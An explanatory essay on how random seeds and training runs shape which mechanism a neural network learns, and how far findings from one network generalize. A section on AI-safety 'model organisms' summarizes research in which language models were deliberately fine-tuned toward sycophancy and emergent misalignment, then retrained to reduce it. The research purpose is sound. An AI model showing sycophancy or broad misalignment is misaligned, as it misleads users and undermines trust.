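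Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing Is Believing*, got a very different result with another training method. They gave each neuron a position in space, penalized long connections, and regularly swapped neurons to shorten the connections. This made a network's parts easy to see. One network trained to add modulo 59 had three modules, which seemed to vote on the answer. Removing any one reduced accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%.

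Liu and colleagues then repeated the training after adding noise with a standard deviation of one millionth to the initial weights. The modules were mostly in the same positions, but the connections from the second layer to the output were "quite different". The researchers conjecture that training has many branching points, where a small change can send a network into another basin. Swapping neurons may have added to the effect, since a tiny difference can determine whether a swap happens. All the networks had similar tree-like structures, so the changed connections don't necessarily mean the networks learned different algorithms.

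In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test of ordinary training. They trained an image classifier to a chosen step, made two copies and slightly changed the weights of one. Both copies then trained on the same batches in the same order, with the same random alterations to the images, so any difference between the finished networks came from that change to the weights.

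At the start of training, changing a single weight was enough to produce a loss barrier between the trained copies. The same small changes had much less effect 0.5% of the way through training. By halfway, only very large changes, about 10% of the size of the initial weights, still produced a barrier. Wider, shallower networks and a slower increase in the learning rate both made training more stable, but combining them did not remove the sensitivity at the start.

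Matching the neurons of the two copies did not lower the barriers, so the copies probably differed by more than the order of their neurons. Their internal activations also differed more when the change was earlier or larger. But Kwok and colleagues did not identify the algorithms the networks used, and networks with different activations can still classify images in much the same way. The experiment shows that tiny differences grow, but it does not show that they determine which type of mechanism a network learns.

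Fine-tuned networks were generally more stable than networks trained from random weights, but more pretraining did not always increase stability. On one language task, copies of BERT that started from the final pretrained checkpoint diverged more than those that started from earlier ones.

### Branching a run from a checkpoint

Kwok and colleagues adapted their method from *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019). In the earlier version, the researchers train a network for k steps, make exact copies, train the copies to the end with different data orders, and check for a barrier between them. Repeating this for many values of k shows when the data order stops affecting which region of low loss the network reaches.

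| Network | Images | Point at which new data orders stop causing barriers |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Handwritten digits | Before training |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% of training |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

For all but the smallest network, the initial weights did not determine which region the network ended up in. When Frankle and colleagues averaged the weights of two copies that had separated at the start, the error rose to the level of guessing. The results hardly changed when the researchers gave the copies of two networks a full-length training run from every branching point, which suggests that copies that separated later did not stay together only because they had less time to drift apart.

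The same design could locate the events that made network 17 linear. Suppose a researcher saves the network every 1,000 steps and trains 50 copies from each checkpoint, each with a new data order. If 20 copies from the initial weights become linear, 21 from step 1,000 and 48 from step 2,000, something between steps 1,000 and 2,000 made the linear rule very likely. The researcher could then repeat those steps with particular batches removed or attention heads weakened.

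### Replaying the evolution of bacteria

Biologists have used this method to study a single evolutionary event. In 1988, Richard Lenski's group started 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from one strain and kept them under identical conditions, freezing samples every 500 generations. The bacteria lived on glucose, but their medium also contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use when oxygen is present. In *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, Blount (2011) investigated why one population evolved the ability to use citrate shortly before generation 31,500. None of the others had done so by generation 50,000.

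One hypothesis was that the ability to use citrate needed a single, extremely rare mutation, which could have happened at any time. Another was that earlier mutations had made the ability easier to acquire. Blount tested these hypotheses by restarting evolution from frozen samples of different ages. If a single rare mutation was enough, old and recent samples should have produced citrate users equally often.

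Blount found no citrate-using mutants among 8.4 trillion cells of the original strain, or among 9 trillion cells descended from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Later samples were significantly more likely to produce them. According to *59,000 generations of bacteria, plus freezer*, the replays eventually yielded 19 of these mutants, the first from samples taken at generation 20,000 or later. This is good evidence that the ability to use citrate depended on earlier mutations, but those mutations did not make it inevitable, because citrate users remained very rare even in replays of later samples.

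Blount also sequenced the genomes of 29 samples and found that, in the final step, a duplicated piece of DNA had placed an inactive gene for a citrate transporter next to a switch that is on when oxygen is present. The replays show when the ability became more likely, but finding how the bacteria acquired it required sequencing.

Minnich and Hovde argue in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* that the result reflects the choice of strain, and that all 12 populations would probably have acquired the ability quickly had they started from another common strain, K12. If so, the long wait is not a general fact about *E. coli*. But the objection doesn't undermine the replays, which compared samples from a population that started with Lenski's strain. Branching experiments on neural networks have the same limitation, since an event that matters under one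 training recipe may be unnecessary under another.

### Separating the initial weights from the data order

A branching experiment that starts at step 0 holds the initial weights fixed and varies the data order. The reverse experiment holds the order fixed and varies the initial weights. Each gives an incomplete answer if the two interact, as they did in Yang and Park's experiments. Here is an extreme invented case:

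| | Data order 1 | Data order 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights A | Linear | Hierarchical |
| Initial weights B | Hierarchical | Linear |

The initial weights and the data order together determine the rule completely, but knowing only one of them would not help to predict it. It would make no sense here to ask which matters more, and an experiment that varied only one would not reveal their interaction.

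The available evidence for language models is less clear than it seemed. The PolyPythias collection includes models with 160 million weights that were meant to differ from an original model only in their initial weights, and others that differ only in data order. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) compared the weights saved at the first two checkpoints and found that the models in the first group actually share both their initial weights and their data order with the original. By the end of training, they were still about as far from the original as the models with different data orders.

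*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) appears to have used the same mislabeled models. It examined how much different kinds of text contribute at each stage of training, and suggested that data order might cause somewhat more variation than initial weights. If it did use those models, its test of initial weights did not actually vary the weights. Its broader finding, that the main stages were similar in most runs, is more reliable because it also rests on runs in which both factors varied.

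Something other than the seeds, perhaps small numerical differences between machines, must have made the mislabeled models' weights diverge from the original's. Distance between weights is a poor guide to mechanisms, but a large distance between two models is therefore also weak evidence that their initial weights or data order differed.

How long the effects of initial weights last also depends on how the network is trained, so there is probably no general answer to how much those weights matter. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) considers one property of the initial weights, their overall scale, and argues that the same architecture can preserve or erase its effects depending on the number of updates, batch size, learning rate and regularization (such as weight decay).

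### Being determined, being predictable and being explained

These results are easier to interpret if we separate three claims about network 17's outcome. The outcome is *determined* if the recipe and seed allow only one result, as they do with fully deterministic settings. It is *predictable* if someone can work it out without running the training to the end. It is *explained* if someone can identify what it depended on.

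A determined outcome can be unpredictable in practice. If a very slight change to one weight can change the outcome, knowing the initial weights to only six digits may not be enough to predict it. Even with the exact weights, there may be no better method than repeating the run, which would give the right answer every time but no more insight than the original run did.

A prediction can also be accurate without explaining anything. Suppose a program examines the weights of 1,000 networks at step 500 and learns to predict their final rules with 95% accuracy. It might rely on a side effect of whatever produces the rule, just as a barometer predicts storms without causing them. A researcher could test this by changing the feature the program uses and seeing whether the final rule changes. He and colleagues' prediction is different because their equations show how changing a frequency's initial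 phase or magnitude would change its growth.

An explanation need not make an outcome predictable. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* points out that biologists use "contingency" both for events that are unlikely and hard to foresee and for events that depend on earlier ones. The ability to use citrate was contingent in both senses. Blount partly explained it by earlier mutations, but even someone who knew about those mutations at generation 20,000 could not have predicted whether or when it would appear.

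None of these studies predicts from a network's initial weights which grammatical rule it will learn. Early behavior may not help much either. All of Qin and colleagues' runs on the original question-formation data passed through a linear stage, so a test during that stage could not have identified the networks that would later become hierarchical.

Extreme sensitivity would also change which explanation of network 17 is useful. If it learned the linear rule rather than the hierarchical one because one initial weight was 0.013107 instead of 0.013108, citing that difference would be correct but nearly useless, since thousands of other tiny changes might have had the same effect. A better explanation would identify the step at which most branches began to end in the linear rule, and what the network had learned by then that made the rule hard to change.

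## What one trained network shows about others

Nobody can yet predict from a network's initial weights which grammatical rule it will learn. A researcher who has worked out how one network forms questions therefore needs some other reason to think that an identically configured network, or a larger model trained on other text, works the same way. Biologists face a similar problem when they generalize from fruit flies and mice. AI researchers have borrowed the term "model organism" from biology, though they often use it to mean something different.

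### From a specimen to a species

*What's so special about model organisms?* (Ankeny and Leonelli, 2011) distinguishes an experiment's *representational target*, the phenomenon under study, from its *representational scope*, the range of organisms to which researchers expect the results to apply. When physiologists studied frogs to learn how mammals breathe, the target was respiration and the scope was mammals. Claims about scope often depend on "a sort of promissory note", an assumption that the experiment doesn't test.

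Ankeny and Leonelli also discuss Mary Morgan's distinction between being representative *of* and being representative *for*. A laboratory mouse is representative of mice and may be representative for humans. We can likewise ask whether network 17 is representative of networks trained with its own recipe and representative for networks trained with other recipes. Its linear rule is not representative of its own recipe, since 80 of the 100 networks are hierarchical.

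Biologists reduce variation within a species by breeding or cloning standard strains. Fixing the training recipe similarly reduces variation among networks, but the seed still varies, and it can determine which rule a network learns. Fixing the seed as well would only produce more copies of network 17.

In *Model Organisms are not (Theoretical) Models*, Levy and Currie object to treating model organisms like theoretical models, an approach they think Ankeny and Leonelli's account suggests. In the 1920s, Vito Volterra wrote equations for an idealized population of predators and prey. He applied the results to fish in the Adriatic because the equations and the fishery shared certain known features. A fruit fly, by contrast, is a specimen of the class that biologists want to understand, so generalizing from it is an empirical extrapolation and requires evidence that the class is uniform in the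 relevant respect. *Are Model Organisms Theoretical Models?* also argues that theoretical modeling lacks this inductive step.

Levy and Currie describe two kinds of evidence for uniformity. One is circumstantial. Hodgkin and Huxley worked out the mechanism of the nerve impulse mainly in squid, and suggested it was widespread because sodium and potassium were already known to have similar effects in frogs, crustaceans and other organisms. The other is shared ancestry, which biologists have relied on to estimate the metabolic rate of the rarely observed colossal squid from measurements of its smaller relatives.

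Circumstantial evidence is easy to collect for networks, because a researcher can run the same OOD test on all of them before studying one in detail. Ancestry is less helpful. The 100 fine-tuned copies of BERT had a common ancestor, yet they differed greatly in how much they relied on shared words, because that difference arose during fine-tuning. Networks trained from scratch share only a recipe. Levy and Currie point out that inferences from ancestry depend on common causes, and a recipe is a common cause too. But the recipe contains no linear rule that network 17 could inherit the way a fly inherits a gene from an ancestor.

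More recent philosophers have tried to combine the two accounts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026), Prieto and Fábregas-Tejeda regard an organism as the carrier of a model, which consists only of the parts that researchers have selected and interpreted. This view fits circuit analysis well, since researchers usually generalize from one circuit rather than the whole network.

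### Networks built to show a trait

In AI safety research, a "model organism" is often a network that researchers have trained to misbehave so that they can study the misbehavior. *on model organisms*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that such networks are closer to what biologists call disease models, such as mouse strains that develop cancer. The tumors in these mice may differ from human tumors, and a network trained to deceive may differ from one that learned to deceive without anyone intending it. The post proposes calling networks that were trained to misbehave "trait models" and reserving "model organism" for networks that come from realistic training pipelines.

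Levy and Currie's account supports this distinction. They accept that an organism can serve as a theoretical model, as when Michael Wade bred flour beetles under different selection regimes to study group selection in general. A trait model is similar. Its builders chose the trait, so its presence is no evidence that the trait occurs elsewhere. But how the network responds to further training must still be found by experiment, and can vary from run to run.

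Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested such responses in 108 networks. They fine-tuned seven language models to show four kinds of misbehavior, including sycophancy (agreeing with a user's wrong answer) and emergent misalignment (broad misbehavior after training on narrow examples, such as risky financial advice). They used five seeds for each of the five smaller models but, to save compute, only one for each of the two largest, which have 70 billion weights. This gave 27 networks for each kind of misbehavior.

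They then trained each network further with methods that make a model's answers more consistent. Two of these methods reduced emergent misalignment in 74% to 76% of runs. Someone who tried either method on a single network would have had about a one in four chance of seeing no reduction. That figure reflects differences between the original models as well as between seeds, so it doesn't measure the seed's effect alone.

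Africa and Mani excluded runs in which the first round of training failed to produce the intended misbehavior. They also dropped a fifth trait, subliminal learning, because they could not produce it reliably across models and datasets. These exclusions make sense in a study of what happens to a trait once a network has it, but they mean the results can't be used to estimate how often the training produces the trait.

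An instilled trait can be stable across training runs while other properties vary. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three runs in which researchers fine-tuned a model with 35 billion weights to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. The measured share of reasoning in Greek was 1.00 in every run, and the length of the reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. In other respects, the seed made more difference than any change to the data or recipe that the researchers tested.

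Even a trait that appears with every seed may depend on details of the training recipe. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) first found that a few well-behaved examples seemed to erase emergent misalignment almost immediately, but later traced most of this effect to differences in response length. When the lengths were evened out, the networks could become misaligned and realigned repeatedly. But *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found little difference between networks trained with different learning schedules.

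### How much a few runs can rule out

Suppose a researcher trains n networks and finds the same mechanism in all of them. If a share q of all runs with this recipe are exceptions, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the share of exceptions:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, all with the same mechanism | Upper bound on the share of exceptions |
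|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |

For large n, the bound is roughly 3/n. Examining a single network rules out almost nothing, because a mechanism that only one run in ten produces will sometimes appear in the first network examined. The results of the three Greek-reasoning runs are compatible with exceptions in more than half of all runs.

The bound marks the limit of what the sample alone can rule out and does not estimate how many exceptions exist. Experience with similar training recipes may justify more confidence, or less if the network is close to the minimum size for its task and scores tend to fall into two clusters.

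The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent draws from the population of interest. The 100 copies of BERT come from 100 fine-tuning runs but share one pretraining run. If a researcher examines several networks and publishes the one with the clearest circuit, that network is not a random draw.

Testing one network on more examples doesn't show whether other networks learned the same mechanism. In the most extreme setting that Liao and Liang studied, two seeds led to opposite conclusions about whether networks relied on a value's rarity, with p-values of 10⁻⁵⁴ and 5 × 10⁻⁸⁸. They write that "either run alone would license a confident attribution". These p-values account only for the choice of test documents, not for variation between seeds.

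### Attention patterns that predict a rule without causing it

With enough networks, researchers can look for an internal feature that indicates which rule each one has learned. Li and colleagues tried this with their 270 parenthesis classifiers, which came from 18 combinations of settings, each with five sets of initial weights and three data orders. They examined attention only on ordinary strings, where counting and nesting give the same answer, and used it to predict which rule each network would follow on strings where the two rules disagree.

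In "())(", only the third position violates the nesting rule, because closing parentheses outnumber opening ones up to that point. Li and colleagues called an attention head *hierarchical* if its attention separated violating positions from the others on at least 80% of the ordinary strings that contained both. A network that only counts parentheses doesn't need this distinction.

Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head gave the nesting rule's answer on more than half of the test strings. Such a head was therefore a good marker of this behavior, though about a third of the networks that behaved this way had no hierarchical head.

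Some of this success could come from the training settings, which strongly affect the rule. Li and colleagues therefore tested predictions on held-out networks, scoring them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the held-out networks had familiar settings, predictions based on the settings alone scored 0.95, compared with 0.85 for predictions based on the heads. When the networks had a combination of depth and weight decay missing from the sample, predictions from the settings scored only 0.54, while those from the heads still scored 0.73.

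The researchers then made every head spread its attention evenly, which removes the pattern but leaves the rest of the network intact. The effect depended on the kind of head:

- **Violation-detecting heads** consistently give violating positions more weight. Without the pattern, networks with these heads followed the nesting rule less often, as one would expect if the heads help to carry it out.
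- **Sign-matching heads** give violating positions more weight only if the string ends at one. Without the pattern, networks whose heads worked this way on the test strings followed the nesting rule *more* often.

Networks with sign-matching heads were more likely to follow the nesting rule, even though the heads themselves suppressed it. Altering one head at a time, or replacing each head's pattern with its average, gave the same result.

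A hypothetical example shows how this is possible. Suppose that learning the nesting rule usually creates a sign-matching head as a side effect. Networks with the head average 85% on the test and those without it average 30%, but removing the head raises the 85% to 90%. The head is then a good sign that a network has learned the rule, even though it slightly lowers the network's score. Li and colleagues suggest that the real heads may be side effects of this kind, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings. They compare their approach to genetic studies that link red hair to painkiller tolerance. A doctor can find such a link useful even though dyeing a patient's hair would not change their response to a drug.

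The result was different for the 79 language models that formed questions. Here the marker was a head in the first three layers that gave substantial attention to the main-clause auxiliary just before the question began. Of the 59 models with such a head, 76% favored the hierarchical rule on the OOD test, and 85% of all models that favored it had the head. These figures imply that about 8 of the 20 models without the head, or 40%, also favored it. Disabling the heads changed average OOD accuracy by less than one percentage point, so the heads seem neither to help nor to hinder the rule. Li and colleagues therefore call the reversal in the parenthesis networks "a proof of existence" and not a general result.

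A marker that predicts a behavior across a population of networks therefore need not cause it in any one of them. A developer could use hierarchical heads to screen a batch of networks without knowing what the heads do. But explaining why one network follows the nesting rule requires evidence from interventions on that network. Conversely, a researcher who studied only one network with a sign-matching head would find that the head works against nesting, and might wrongly conclude that such heads are typical of networks that count.

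Even within one network, a result may not carry over to other inputs. Flattening the attention lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average, and this effect correlated only weakly (0.24) with the effect on strings where the rules disagree.

### Collections of networks and individual differences

Li and colleagues could train hundreds of networks because theirs were small. Researchers studying larger language models often depend on collections that others have trained. An early one, MultiBERTs (Sellam and colleagues, 2022), contains 25 BERT models, each pretrained from a different seed, so it covers variation that the 100 fine-tuned copies leave out. Biderman and colleagues cite it as evidence that even high-level findings can depend on the seed. A mechanism found in all 25 BERT models could still be missing from up to 11% of such runs. One found in all ten models of a given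 size in PolyPythias, a later collection of the same kind, could be missing from up to 26%.

Neuroscientists who use networks as models of the brain have a similar reason to study more than one. In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers that differed only in their initial weights. The networks were about equally accurate, but their internal representations differed substantially, especially beyond the early layers. Mehrer and colleagues recommended basing conclusions on groups of networks, much as experimenters study several human or animal subjects.

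But a group average can also mislead. In *EvoXplain*, Bensmail (2026) trained networks to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, with 200 runs on each of five divisions of the data. Accuracy was about 85% and hardly varied between runs. Bensmail then used SHAP, a standard attribution method, to estimate how much each input, such as age or marital status, raised or lowered each network's predictions.

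In all five divisions, these profiles formed two clusters. The entropies Bensmail reports for the split imply that the smaller cluster contained about 34% to 41% of the runs. In one case, networks from different clusters gave the same person nearly the same probability of a high income, but the explanations attributed it to different inputs. Averaging the profiles could therefore produce what Bensmail calls a "ghost explanation", which describes none of the networks. On a second dataset, about breast tumors, the networks formed a single cluster.

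Bensmail does not claim that the clusters are causal mechanisms. SHAP relates inputs to outputs without tracing the computation between them, so two networks that work in much the same way could still have different profiles if they weigh related inputs differently. The experiment is good evidence that SHAP explanations can depend on the seed, but weaker evidence that the networks contain different types of mechanism.

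### What recurs across seeds

Many findings carry over from one seed to another. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared three seeds on 3,264 combinations of grammatical phenomenon and configuration. For each combination, it converted each model's accuracy into a learning score between 0 and 1, then took the difference between the highest and lowest scores. The median difference was 0.020, and 90% of the differences were at most 0.160. For models that score well above the guessing level of 50%, these two values correspond to about 1 and 8 percentage points of accuracy.

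That score would be a poor way to detect competing rules, because it shrinks differences between accuracies below 50%. A model that always prefers the ungrammatical sentence (0% accuracy) and one that might be guessing (50%) would have learning scores only 0.07 apart. In question formation, some networks consistently apply the linear rule, and the score could make them hard to distinguish from networks that are guessing.

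*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found strikingly similar large-scale internal structure in four models trained with different seeds. It studied only one of them closely and did not determine where the smaller differences came from. The paper acknowledges a tension between wanting a method to find universal structure and wanting it to detect real differences between seeds.

Whether a finding about one network holds for others often depends on what the finding is about. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that the field lacks a coherent theory of when claims about mechanisms carry over from one model to another, and proposes several respects in which two models' mechanisms might correspond. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) compares language models with 14 million weights trained from different seeds. Their ability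 to work out the meaning of ambiguous words developed in very similar ways, but the most important attention heads were in different layers. A claim about when the ability appears would therefore transfer better than a claim about which layers it relies on. Likewise, the networks that learned to combine members of a group shared general principles but used different representations.

Networks in Liao and Liang's experiments also changed mechanisms at similar times, even though they did not all learn the same final rule. They first copied a value from a fixed position, then learned to look up the right item. They made this change before step 1,000 when documents repeated the old value 16 times, but near step 6,000 when documents repeated it three times. Liao and Liang conclude that the data can determine which mechanism a network learns only if the training objective favors one of the alternatives.

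That criterion is too strict as a general rule, though it is a useful warning. The Clock and Pizza algorithms both give the right answer to every modular sum, yet a network's attention rate and width usually determine which one it learns. Other parts of the training configuration can favor one mechanism even when the objective does not, so the mechanism need not vary from seed to seed just because several would work equally well.

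### What a study of one run can claim

For the largest models, there may be no second training run to examine. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that even repeated fine-tuning is rare because it is expensive. The study used three seeds and combined the results partly by majority vote, which indicates the more common outcome but hides any exceptions. Bensmail suggests using several fine-tuning runs or saved checkpoints instead of full retraining. These can reveal some variation, but not how a new pretraining run would turn out.

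A study of a single run can still establish how that network works if interventions support the account. If a company has deployed that network, this may be all anyone needs to know. Studying one run can also show that a training recipe can produce a mechanism, or refute a claim that every network of some kind works the same way. For example, one Pizza network was enough to show that Transformers do not all use Clock to add.

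One trained network can't show how common its mechanism is among identically configured networks, and error bars from that one network should not imply that it can. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports this limit clearly. It used one fine-tuning seed for each combination of model and dataset, and it states that its uncertainty estimates cover variation in the evaluation data but not the full variation between fine-tuning runs.

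Researchers can still propose that a mechanism is widespread, as long as they say which recipes they mean and give a reason to expect it there. *Models and mechanisms*, a paper on extrapolation from animals to humans, points out that such proposals are difficult because researchers have to judge whether a model is suitable while knowing only a little about the target. This difficulty is often easier to overcome with networks. It took detailed work to discover how Pizza adds, but Zhong and colleagues could then check hundreds of other networks automatically.
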